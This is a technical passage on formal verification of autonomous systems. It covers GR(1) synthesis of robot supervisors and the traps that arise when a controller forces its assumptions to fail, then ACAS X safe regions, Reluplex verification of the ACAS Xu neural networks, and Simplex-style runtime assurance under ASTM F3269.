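Dennis describes a search-and-rescue rover for which researchers tried to verify the other modules too. One agent chooses where to search, a planner computes routes, and another agent carries them out. Each module has a contract stating its assumptions and guarantees. From the contracts, the researchers derived that if the battery is too low for every available route, the rover will eventually head for its charger, provided a route there exists. They used a different formal method for the planner and AJPF for the agent that chooses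 where to search. This agent's contract covers every possible set of locations, but AJPF checked it only for those the researchers had put into its environment.

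## Robot supervisors generated from a specification

The platoon and satellite researchers checked human-written decision programs for mistakes. With reactive synthesis, people write only the specification, and an algorithm generates the program. An early example in driving used the Urban Challenge, the competition in which Alice got stuck in a left turn. In *Automatically synthesizing a planning and control subsystem for the DARPA urban challenge*, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2008) generated part of a vehicle's software from a high-level description of the competition's requirements. They guaranteed that the vehicle would obey traffic laws among other cars, as long as its sensor information was correct. They also claimed that the approach eliminates human error. A September 2026 study gives good reason to doubt that claim, because some of its generated robot controllers satisfied their specifications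 and still abandoned their tasks.

### A game against the environment

For a robot, the synthesized controller is often a *supervisor*, which chooses among ready-made actions such as "move" or "grasp". In each round of the game, the environment sets the inputs, such as whether an action has failed, and the supervisor responds with its next action. A specification is *realizable* if some strategy for the supervisor satisfies it whatever the environment does. If so, the synthesizer returns such a strategy as a finite-state machine.

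Generating a supervisor from a specification in full linear temporal logic usually takes too much computation. *GR(1) Synthesis for LTL Specification Patterns* notes that, in the worst case, the number of steps is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. If a formula of length n took 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, going from n = 5 to n = 6 would raise the number from about 4 billion to 18 billion billion. One exponential comes from turning the formula into an automaton, and the other from removing the automaton's guesses. The automaton that checked the survey aircraft could guess which fault would never lead to a landing, but a player has to act without knowing the future.

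Many researchers therefore use a restricted form called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1:

(initial assumptions ∧ safety assumptions ∧ liveness assumptions) → (initial guarantees ∧ safety guarantees ∧ liveness guarantees).

The initial conditions describe the first state. Each safety condition restricts a single state or a single step, and each liveness condition has the form □◇p, which means p must keep recurring forever. These limits let the algorithm work directly on the states of the game. Its running time grows with the square of the number of states, according to *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019). Thirty yes-or-no variables can produce a billion states, so the running time is still singly exponential in the number of variables. Even with these limits, GR(1) can express most of the well-known patterns for temporal requirements, as *Spectra* (2019) notes.

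The supervisor can enforce the guarantees on one side of the arrow, but the assumptions on the other side only describe how the designers expect the environment to behave. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) makes this distinction explicit.

### A delivery that may fail

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel to a table. At each step, its supervisor chooses *drive* (try to reach the table), *log* (record a message) or *finished* (end the task). The environment answers each drive with *arrived* or *failed*. A first specification might be:

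| | Assumptions about the environment | Guarantees by the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | There is no report yet | The robot has not finished |
| Safety | Every drive gets exactly one report at the next step, and no report comes without a drive | The supervisor logs each failure before it drives again. It chooses *finished* only after the robot has arrived, and *finished* then stays true |
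| Liveness | None | □◇ *finished* |

Because *finished* stays true, the liveness guarantee simply means that the robot eventually finishes.

The synthesizer works backwards, starting with the set of states in which the robot has finished. It repeatedly adds any state in which the supervisor has a choice that leads into the set however the environment responds. It adds the state just after *arrived*, because the supervisor can then choose *finished*. But the environment can respond to every drive with *failed*, so the synthesizer never adds the starting state, which makes the specification unrealizable.

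The designers need to assume that driving eventually works. They might try

□◇ (*drive* → ○ *arrived*),

intending it to mean that attempts to drive succeed again and again. But the implication is also true whenever the robot isn't driving. After each failure the robot spends a step logging, which satisfies the assumption, so the environment can still make every drive fail.

A natural repair is to add a flag, *owed*, which the supervisor sets when the robot starts to drive and clears only when it arrives. The flag stays up while the robot logs a failure. The new assumption is

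□◇ (*owed* → ○ *arrived*).

Now, if the robot keeps trying, an environment that makes every drive fail violates the assumption, because *owed* is always true and *arrived* never is. The specification has become realizable, and one sensible winning strategy is to drive, log any failure and try again.

### Winning by giving up

Another winning strategy is to drive once and, if the drive fails, log messages forever. The flag stays up because the robot hasn't arrived, and the environment can't signal an arrival because the robot isn't driving. The assumption is therefore false, so the whole implication is true.

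| What happens | Assumption | Goal | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drives fail, the third succeeds and the robot finishes | True | True | True |
| The robot keeps trying and every drive fails | False | False | True |
| One drive fails and the robot logs for ever | False | False | True |

The environment is at fault in the second row and the supervisor in the third, but the formula does not distinguish the two cases. Neither does the algorithm. It counts a set of states as winning if the supervisor can stay there forever while a liveness assumption goes unfulfilled, so it does not favor a strategy that tries again.

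GR(1) synthesis already blocks one version of this trick. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) explains that the supervisor may break a safety guarantee only after the environment has violated an assumption, so it can't break one first to force a violation. This rule doesn't stop the robot that logs for ever, because that robot breaks no safety guarantee.

A specification is *well-separated* if the supervisor cannot force the environment to violate its assumptions. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, developed a check for this property, applied it to 79 specifications and found that many were not well-separated. The check runs the usual algorithm on an altered game. It drops the supervisor's initial and safety guarantees and replaces its liveness goal with "false", which no strategy can achieve. The supervisor can then win only by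 making an assumption fail. If it can win from any state that the environment can reach, the specification is not well-separated. In the delivery example, the supervisor wins the altered game by raising the flag and never driving. The check allows this because the rule for setting the flag is one of the dropped guarantees.

Other researchers have changed the synthesis. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert look for controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even where the specification would let them. The method in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* requires that, at every point in a run, the environment still has some way to satisfy its liveness assumptions. Either requirement would rule out a controller that logs for ever.

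### Six comparisons

In *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), Conner, Luzier and colleagues studied how the wording of such specifications affects the supervisors generated from them. Their software takes a list of a robot's actions, the possible outcomes of each, and the rules of the task, and turns these into a GR(1) specification. It then runs a synthesizer called slugs and translates the resulting strategy into a state machine that can run on the robot.

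The six comparisons covered four domains: a coffee maker, with and without failures; a puzzle in which a farmer ferries a wolf, a goat and some corn across two rivers; a simulated robot that fetches butter and bread, with and without closed doors; and a quadcopter that flies through gates.

A robot's actions can be encoded as one yes-or-no variable each or as a single number. For the quadcopter's 51 actions, that means 51 variables or a six-bit number. With the statement of progress that worked best, the single-number encoding was faster in five of the six comparisons. For the fetching robot with doors, it cut the time from more than seven hours to about four minutes. Those times come from one run of each encoding, however, and in a separate test of the single-number encoding, the order in which the specification declared its variables changed the time by a factor of up to 99.

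The statement of progress mattered more, because it could determine whether there was a usable supervisor at all. One option, "Fair-Outcome", is to assume that the environment lets repeated attempts succeed, with or without a flag like *owed*. The other, "System-Goal", makes no such assumption and loosens the supervisor's goal instead. For the delivery robot, the goal would be

□◇ (*finished* ∨ (*drive* ∧ ○ *failed*)),

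which means that, again and again, the robot either has finished or has a drive fail. A robot that keeps trying satisfies this formula even if every drive fails. A robot that gives up after one failure violates it.

The results below omit the coffee maker without failures, for which the options are the same. "Usable" means that the strategy passed a later audit and the software turned it into a state machine. "Trap" means that the specification was realizable but the strategy could enter a cycle from which the goal was unreachable.

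| | Fair-Outcome, no flag | Fair-Outcome, with flag | System-Goal, no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee maker with failures | Usable | Usable | Usable |
| Two rivers | Unrealizable | Usable | Usable |
| Fetching robot, no doors | Unrealizable | Trap | Usable |
| Fetching robot, with doors | Unrealizable | Trap | Usable |
| Quadcopter | Usable | Trap | Usable |

For the fetching robot with doors, the Fair-Outcome results cover only the numbered encoding, because the other runs did not finish within ten hours.

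For the fetching robot without doors, Conner and colleagues ran the version with flags 44 times, using both encodings and 22 variable orders. Every strategy contained a trap. In one, the robot could enter a three-state cycle in which it repeated the put-down action and never moved again. Its flag for an unfinished move stayed set, as in the delivery example, and the environment could no longer satisfy its assumption. The memory and time used in synthesis were little indication of the problem. Peak memory use, measured by the size of the synthesizer's diagrams, was within 6% of that for the System-Goal version, and checking realizability took 1.4 to 2 times as long.

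Conner and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a guarantee that the supervisor keeps retrying any action whose flag is up, but the strategies for the coffee maker and the fetching robot did not change. Once the supervisor has made the assumption false, it no longer has to meet any of its liveness guarantees, including the new one.

### Auditing the strategy

Since realizability doesn't rule out traps, Conner and colleagues wrote an auditor that examines each finished strategy as a graph:

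1. It visits every reachable state and checks that the state has a successor and that each action gets exactly one matching report. A state with no successor is a deadlock.
2. It sorts the states into groups in which every state can reach every other. Any loop lies inside one group.
3. It marks each group that contains both a loop and the goal, then every group with a path to one of these.
4. It reports any unmarked group that contains a loop as a trap.

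In the delivery strategy that gives up, the logging state loops back to itself and has no path to *finished*, so the auditor reports a trap. In the strategy that tries again, driving and logging also form a loop, but the robot leaves the loop when it arrives, so the strategy passes.

Conner and colleagues prove that a completed audit finds every defect of these kinds and raises no false alarms about them. Their longest audit of a newly synthesized strategy took 75 milliseconds, in a run that took more than five minutes in total.

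Passing the check means that a path to the goal always exists, but the robot may never take it. For example, the retry strategy passes even though every drive might fail. System-Goal has a similar limit, since its guarantee that the robot finishes holds only if failures eventually stop. If failures keep occurring, even with successes in between, the supervisor can satisfy the formula without the robot ever finishing.

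Every trap in the study came from a specification that failed the well-separation check, but several specifications that failed it still produced usable supervisors. Some of these failures were close to false alarms. The fetching robot's specification assumed that the robot never carries two items. The check dropped the supervisor's own rule against picking up a second item, so it found a violation that the real supervisor could not cause. When Conner and colleagues reworded the assumption to refer to the next step, this alarm disappeared in all seven specifications they tested, and the strategies stayed the same. The two specifications that produced traps still failed the check because of their flags.

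The audit is better evidence about the supervisor that will run, but it covers only that strategy. The synthesizer may return a different strategy from the same specification if someone declares the variables in another order. A failed well-separation check is a warning about every strategy the synthesizer could return from that specification.

### What "correct by construction" covers

Researchers commonly call synthesized programs "correct-by-construction", as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) do in their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. Even the supervisors with traps are correct in the narrow sense that each satisfied its formula, assuming the synthesizer had no bugs.

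Synthesis does remove one class of errors found in the earlier cases. A synthesized supervisor has a response to every report that its assumptions permit, whereas the satellite agent had no plan for a thruster that broke a second time. Synthesis can also expose conflicting requirements. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore, where one driving handbook suggests leaving a metre when passing a parked vehicle and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. On a narrow road with a badly parked car, a vehicle that must follow both rules and keep moving has no winning strategy. An engineer writing the program by hand might favour one rule without noticing the conflict, whereas a synthesizer would report the specification as unrealizable. A person would still have to decide which rule the vehicle may break.

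Other errors move into the specification, where they can be hard to see. The flag was a reasonable answer to a real problem, and it made the specification realizable, which designers would normally take as a good sign. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, found that published specifications often contain vacuous elements, which add nothing to the specification's meaning. The first assumption about driving was nearly vacuous. It seemed to guarantee that attempts would succeed, but it allowed every attempt to fail.

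The choice of goal also affects what a proof shows. The quadcopter's goal was to reach either *finished* or *failed*, so an aborted flight met the goal. This makes sense for an aircraft, which may need to land instead of trying again, and it explains why Fair-Outcome worked there without a flag. But a clean audit of this supervisor shows only that the program can always reach an end, which may be an abort.

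Conner and colleagues flew the quadcopter more than a dozen times with System-Goal supervisors from both encodings. The aircraft completed its planned route in the uneventful flights. In several others, the external tracking system briefly lost the aircraft's position and the onboard software aborted the route. Each time, the supervisor logged the failure and had the aircraft land and disarm. Before the flights, the team had forced failures in simulation and confirmed that the state machine followed the audited strategy.

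These trials tested the translation from strategy to running code, the messages between programs and the aircraft's physical response, none of which the proofs cover. The synthesis also assumes that every action ends in one accurate report. A few times during the flights, the software did report a failure after losing the aircraft's position, but the flights provide much less evidence about tracking that becomes inaccurate without dropping out. If the software then reported "completed" for a manoeuvre that had gone wrong, even a correct supervisor would start the next action.

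Conner and colleagues describe the flights as exploratory and did not systematically record how many flights each supervisor made or how they ended. The flights therefore can't establish a failure rate, but they are reasonable evidence that one of the supervisor's recovery procedures works on a real aircraft.

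## Aircraft collision avoidance: proofs about a table and a neural network

The quadcopter's supervisor was small enough for a program to audit in milliseconds. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leads the development of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners. Its decisions also come from an algorithm rather than a programmer, but they fill a table that covers more than 648 billion situations. For uncrewed aircraft, researchers compressed a similar table into neural networks, which have no entries to look up.

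### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

ACAS X advises a pilot to change or hold the aircraft's vertical speed so that another aircraft, the intruder, does not come too close. A *near mid-air collision* occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The system has 16 advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It can also report "clear of conflict", which leaves the pilot free to choose any vertical speed.

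The designers of its predecessor, TCAS, worked from the geometry of flight paths. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how the designers of ACAS X used optimization instead:

1. They built a *Markov decision process*, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. It estimates how likely the aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, with or without an advisory.
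2. They attached a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to each advisory.
3. An algorithm computed how well each advisory could be expected to turn out from each state, and stored the results as a table of scores.
4. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the nearest entries, corrects the scores for factors such as nearby ground, and issues the advisory with the best score.

For example, if the penalty were 10,000 points for a near collision and 1 point for an advisory, an advisory would be worth issuing when it cut the chance of a near collision by more than 1 in 10,000.

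Jeannin and colleagues say that researchers often choose collision avoidance as a case study because it has a "very clear specification". The positions of the two aircraft determine whether a near collision has happened, whereas no such calculation can determine whether a car overtook "reasonably". The requirement still needs qualifying. Nobody can prove that near collisions never happen, because no advisory can help two aircraft that meet head-on too late to manoeuvre. Pilots also won't accept a system that interrupts them too often, so ACAS X is designed to withhold a strong advisory in some cases.

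### Where an advisory is safe

Jeannin and colleagues derived a *safe region* for each advisory instead of verifying the table directly. A safe region is a set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory always prevents a near collision. Like the model of Alice, their model is hybrid, with discrete advisories and continuous motion. It assumes that ACAS X knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly, that neither aircraft turns, and that the intruder keeps a constant velocity. For most advisories, it also assumes that the pilot responds within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second squared.

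Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and closing at 500 feet per second. ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at at least 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). If the pilot reacts at once, the aircraft takes about 3 seconds to reach that climb rate. From then on, its total climb t seconds after the instruction is at least 25t − 39 feet.

- If the intruder starts 5,000 feet away, it comes within 500 feet horizontally after 9 seconds. By then the aircraft has climbed at least 186 feet, so the advisory is safe.
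- If the intruder starts 3,000 feet away, the aircraft has only 5 seconds and may have climbed just 86 feet, so the advisory is not safe.
- If the intruder starts 5,000 feet away but the pilot takes 5 seconds to react, the aircraft may have climbed only 61 feet, so the advisory is again not safe.

The researchers then used a theorem prover for hybrid systems to show that no near collision can occur in the model if every advisory comes from its safe region. The proof covers any number of advisories and every way the pilot might comply with them. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) puts the human effort at hundreds of hours and presents a method that automatically derives usable formulas for such regions.

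The theorem makes it possible to check the present state instead of every possible future. It also does not depend on the table, so the FAA can reuse the regions for new versions, and errors in the designers' probabilities do not affect the proof.

### Fifteen billion counterexamples

To apply the theorem, the researchers needed to evaluate the regions at every point in the table. Their original formula referred to all future times, which suited the proof but was impractical to calculate for so many points. They therefore described the regions by their borders, which consist of parabolas and straight lines, and proved that this description is equivalent to the original formula. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) revisits the two descriptions and shows how a safety proof for one can carry over to the other.

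The 2015 study counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advisory was outside its safe region but another advisory was inside its own. With a pilot delay of three seconds, it found 15,160,434,734 counterexamples, or 2.3% of the points. The other 97.7% were "safe or unresolvable", which includes points where no advisory was provably safe.

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), the longer account, again reports about 15 billion counterexamples, but says that this check covered only the 196 billion points where no advisory was already in force. Counterexamples make up nearly 8% of those points. At another 10 to 13 billion points, no advisory passed.

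In one counterexample from 2015, the aircraft is climbing at 50 feet per second. An intruder 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher is descending at the same rate, and the two are closing at 180 feet per second. If both kept these rates, they would pass after about 22 seconds with the climbing aircraft more than 1,000 feet above the intruder. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". The pilot levels off 155 feet above the starting altitude, the intruder descends to 89 feet above it, and they pass with 67 feet between them.

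The main cause was a poor estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers set out to improve. This is good evidence that the method finds real faults, but weaker evidence that only a proof could have found them, because the 2016 paper describes a similar case that the ACAS X team had independently discovered through simulation.

Most of the counterexamples were less serious. The safe regions assume that the pilot might follow the first advisory forever, but ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. When the researchers ran many of the counterexamples through the full system, later advisories resolved many but not all of them. They therefore derived a second kind of region, called *safeable*, in which a follow-up advisory can still prevent a near collision. They tested the whole table against these regions under 16 combinations of delay and acceleration, which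 took about eight days on 480 processor cores. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million.

In one remaining case, both aircraft were descending, and the intruder was 300 feet higher and descending faster. The table's advisory was to maintain the descent. After that, even the strongest follow-up advisory could not prevent a near collision, although an immediate climb would have prevented it.

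A point outside a region isn't necessarily dangerous, because the regions are conservative. A table with no counterexamples may still give unsafe advice between its entries. Suppose advisory A scores 10 at one entry and 0 at the next, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 6 at both. C is never the best choice at an entry, but halfway between them A and B each score 5 and C has the highest score, 6. A check of the entries would never examine C. The comparison also left out the corrections that ACAS X makes to the scores in flight, so it tested only the system's central component.

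### From two gigabytes to three megabytes

ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, advises horizontal turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports concern about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. Developers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table's scores, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

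A network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. It has six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total. Because the inputs are continuous, a tester can no longer check every possible input, and a network that gives the right advisory at each sampled point might still give a wrong one between them.

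### Splitting a neuron into cases

Each hidden neuron computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs, and then outputs max(0, z), a function called a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. If z is positive, the neuron is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Both cases are linear, so once a solver has fixed the case for every neuron, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, which standard algorithms handle well. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

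Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output y is their sum. Suppose x is between −1 and 1, and the question is whether y can exceed 1.5. Each neuron outputs at most 1, so y is at most 2, which doesn't settle the question. The solver can then split the first neuron into its two cases:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
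|---|---|---|
| Active, so x ≥ 0 | Must be inactive, because −x ≤ 0 | y = x, at most 1 |
| Inactive, so x ≤ 0 | Outputs −x | y = −x, at most 1 |

Neither case allows y to reach 1.5, so y can't exceed 1.5 for any of the infinitely many inputs. The one split also determined the second neuron's state, so that neuron didn't need a split of its own. If the question had been whether y can exceed 0.5, the solver could have returned x = 0.8 as an example.

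Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, postpones these splits. It starts with trial values that may violate some of the constraints and repairs the violations one at a time, splitting a neuron only after repairing it five times. In practice, it often needed to split only about 10% of the neurons.

### The 2017 results

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, each on between one and 45 of the networks. These are seven of them:

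| Situation and property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold, so it remains a favoured choice | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 4.6 days |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
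| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours |

Reluplex proved the other three properties for one network each, in 5.5 to 50 hours. These results were impressive in 2017, when other dedicated tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

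The two violated properties show that the significance of a violation depends on what behavior people wanted. The researchers later judged the 35 violations of one property acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The other property was violated because the network disagreed with the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

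The researchers also checked how far they could change an input without changing the advisory. At one test point, a proof for changes of up to 0.01 took six seconds, while one for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours. A larger region usually leaves more neurons undecided, so the difficulty of a check depends on more than the number of neurons.

### Verification tools in 2026

The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard benchmark in an annual competition for neural-network verifiers. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Eleven teams entered 13 tools in July 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The ACAS Xu benchmark had 186 questions and a total time limit of six hours, an average of less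 than two minutes per question. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, while the largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million. A tool may time out on a question and score nothing, so these sizes indicate what researchers are attempting to verify, not necessarily what they have verified.

Much of the progress comes from better bounds. In the two-neuron example, bounding each neuron separately gave y ≤ 2. But for x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two linear bounds add up to 1, so y is at most 1, which proves without splitting either neuron that y never exceeds 1.5. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds of this kind on graphics processors and splits neurons only where the bounds are too loose.

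A "proved" result can be hard for others to check, whereas anyone can test a counterexample by running the network on it. The organizers don't know the right answers in advance, so they reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10, but a wrong proof that nobody refutes still earns points. A positive result also means different things for different tools. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds after a search that its developer describes as "unsound", and another, NNV, has a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

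Rounding adds a further difficulty, because a proof usually treats the network as a function of exact real numbers, but a computer rounds every intermediate result. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic for speed, and it measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 of its main calculation steps. These checks increased confidence in its answers but did not guarantee them.

Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to miss the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample refutes a proof only if it meets the specification exactly when the organizers run the network with fixed software. If its output misses by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample can't count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a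 compromise, because a different implementation of the network could still give a different answer very close to the limit. An aircraft's computer may run a different implementation.

### One output, one encounter, one flight

A safety case for a collision-avoidance network can involve three claims:

- **Output:** for every input in a given range, the network's advisory has a stated property.
- **Encounter:** if the aircraft keeps following the network's advisories, no near collision occurs.
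- **Flight:** the real aircraft, with its sensors, computers and surrounding traffic, avoids near collisions reliably enough.

Reluplex proves claims about a network's outputs, which don't guarantee that the aircraft avoids a collision. Suppose it proves that a network never returns "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. The network could still alternate each second between "strong left" and "strong right". Each advisory turns the aircraft by 3 degrees per second, so its heading would return to its original value every two seconds. The aircraft would fly almost straight at the intruder even though every output satisfied the property. The networks' bias towards repeating the previous advisory makes this unlikely, but the property doesn't rule it out.

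Proving a claim about an encounter requires *closed-loop* analysis, in which the network's output changes the aircraft's position and the new position becomes the next input. Some of the competition's tools can do this, though not as part of the competition. One approach is to calculate all the positions the aircraft could reach before the next advisory, then all the advisories the network could issue from those positions, and repeat. Each calculation usually produces a set slightly larger than the true one, and the excess can build up until the result includes collisions that could never happen. If the set includes some positions where the network advises "left" and others where it advises "right", the analysis must follow both.

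Research on closed loops therefore often uses much smaller networks. The competition's questions about controller stability use networks with 275 to about 4,000 parameters. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* sets up a two-dimensional encounter in which an intruder tries to intercept the aircraft. The avoidance network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons.

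The safe regions could also connect a network's outputs to whole encounters. If a verifier showed that every advisory from the network falls inside the matching region, the theorem would cover the rest of the encounter. Katz and colleagues proposed combining the two methods. A network verifier can check the space between sample points, which the comparison with the table could not. But the regions that Jeannin and colleagues derived are for climbs and descents, so ACAS Xu would need new ones for turns. Curved borders would also be a problem for a solver such as Reluplex, which accepts only linear conditions, though the competition's new specification language allows nonlinear ones.

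Even a complete proof about encounters would depend on how it models the intruder. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes one of the strongest assumptions by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder's pilot makes independent decisions and may make matters worse out of confusion. Sensor errors remain a separate problem.

Simulation can include many of these details. According to Katz and colleagues, earlier certification methods included tests on 1.5 million simulated encounters, and other simulations of ACAS X used tracks from recorded flights. These simulations cover only a sample of the possible encounters, but they can estimate how often a near collision would occur in realistic traffic. A count of counterexamples can't provide that estimate because it gives very rare situations the same weight as common ones. Jeannin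 and colleagues turned many of their counterexamples into simulated encounters to stress-test the full system.

Flight tests could help validate the assumptions behind both the proofs and the simulations by providing evidence about sensor errors, communication delays and how quickly an aircraft responds. But there are too few flight tests for them to be a good way of finding a rare fault in a table or network. Jeannin and colleagues also suggested using the safe regions during flight, checking each advisory before the pilot receives it and replacing it if it fails the check.

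## Monitors and backup controllers around an unverified planner

If a computer checked each collision-avoidance advisory just before the pilot received it, as Jeannin and colleagues suggested, nobody would have to verify the table or network that produced the advisory. Runtime assurance applies this idea to whole planners. Engineers leave the planner unverified and concentrate on a few simpler parts that can take control away from it. The best-known design is *Simplex*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has four parts:

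- A complex planner normally controls the vehicle.
- A trusted backup controller can do something simple, such as brake to a stop.
- A monitor repeatedly checks whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe if it took over now.
- A switch passes on the commands of either the planner or the backup, as the monitor directs.

The monitor doesn't have to judge whether the planner's decisions are good, so it can be far simpler than the planner. If a car takes a strange route or changes lanes for no reason, the monitor will leave the planner in control as long as the backup could still prevent a crash.

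### Switching with 50 metres left

Suppose the planner is driving a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup can brake at 5 m/s². As calculated earlier, braking takes 40 metres, and a half-second delay between the monitor's decision and the moment the brakes take hold adds another 10. For a speed v, a delay t and a deceleration b, the backup can stop the car in time only if the distance x to the obstacle satisfies

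x ≥ vt + v²/2b.

Here the stopping distance is 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 50 metres, so the monitor must switch to the backup with at least 50 metres left. If it switches at 49 metres, the car will hit the obstacle at about 3 m/s even if the backup brakes exactly as designed.

In practice, the threshold has to be higher. A monitor that checks ten times a second gets a new reading every 2 metres. If it reads 51 metres and does nothing, the next reading will be 49, so it has to switch at any reading below 52. The planner might also accelerate during the half-second delay. At 2 m/s², the car would reach 21 m/s before braking began and would need about 54 metres to stop instead of 50.

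With those allowances, the proof is short. At every check, either the car will still have enough room to stop at the next check, or the backup takes over now. The proof depends on the assumed deceleration but not on the planner's code. The table shows what happens if the monitor assumes 5 m/s² and switches at 50 metres, but the road is too slippery for the car to brake that hard.

| Real deceleration | Distance needed | Speed when the car reaches the obstacle |
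|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 50 metres | 0 |
| 4 m/s² | 60 metres | 8.9 m/s (32 km/h) |
| 3 m/s² | 77 metres | 12.6 m/s (46 km/h) |
| 2 m/s² | 110 metres | 15.5 m/s (56 km/h) |

If the brakes are 20% weaker than assumed, the car still has almost half its speed at the obstacle, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres and this one reaches the obstacle before covering them.

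A cautious designer could assume a braking deceleration of 2 m/s² in all weather and switch to the backup at 110 metres. On a dry road, the backup would then keep stopping the car for obstacles that the planner was about to avoid comfortably. Estimating the road's grip during the drive would allow a better threshold, but the guarantee would depend on that estimate.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets out requirements for this kind of design on uncrewed aircraft. The standards organisation ASTM first approved the document, F3269, in 2017 and lists the 2021 edition, F3269-21, as active.

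The standard applies to any "complex function" that hasn't gone through aviation's usual design checks, including machine learning and off-the-shelf software. It distinguishes two limits. If the system leaves the *predefined bounds*, the runtime assurance has failed. The *trigger threshold* lies inside those bounds, and crossing it activates the backup. For the car, reaching the obstacle would violate the bounds, and the 50-metre line is the threshold.

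The main requirements are:

- The designer must develop the monitor, switch, backup and input checks to the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment demands.
- The designer must quantify every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.
- The monitor must detect behaviour that would take the aircraft out of its safe state, and must select a backup that keeps it within the bounds.
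- The switch must take instructions only from the monitor and pass on exactly one source of commands at a time.
- The backup must be ready when the monitor selects it, and must use only data that has passed the input checks.
- The designer must work out where the protection applies and ensure that the system is used only there.

That last requirement is the most demanding. ASTM defines the system's coverage as the set of conditions in which at least one monitor *and* at least one backup have been assured. Suppose engineers have shown that a car's monitor works on wet and dry roads, but have tested and analysed the backup only on dry ones, so the system's coverage is limited to dry roads. If it starts to rain, the monitor may correctly detect danger and hand control to a backup that engineers haven't assured for wet roads.

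The standard recommends keeping false alarms to an acceptable rate and preventing rapid switching between the planner and the backup controller, but it leaves the numbers to the designer. It also recommends against using a monitor to make up for a poorly designed planner. Designers who follow the standard may be able to upgrade the planner after certification with little change to the approval, which is attractive for software that learns.

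ASTM's example of a working system is a ground-collision avoidance system of the kind fitted to US Air Force F-16s. The unassured function is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. When impact is imminent, an autopilot takes over, flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. This is close to an ideal case for Simplex because the ground doesn't move, a computer can calculate the aircraft's distance from it, and flying away from it is nearly always the right response.

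Input data can be harder to assure for other systems than for the F-16. ASTM requires checks that readings are in range and consistent with each other. Those checks would catch a compass heading of 400 degrees, but they may not catch a camera system reporting an empty road when someone is lying on it, because an empty road is a plausible reading.

### Shields that block single actions

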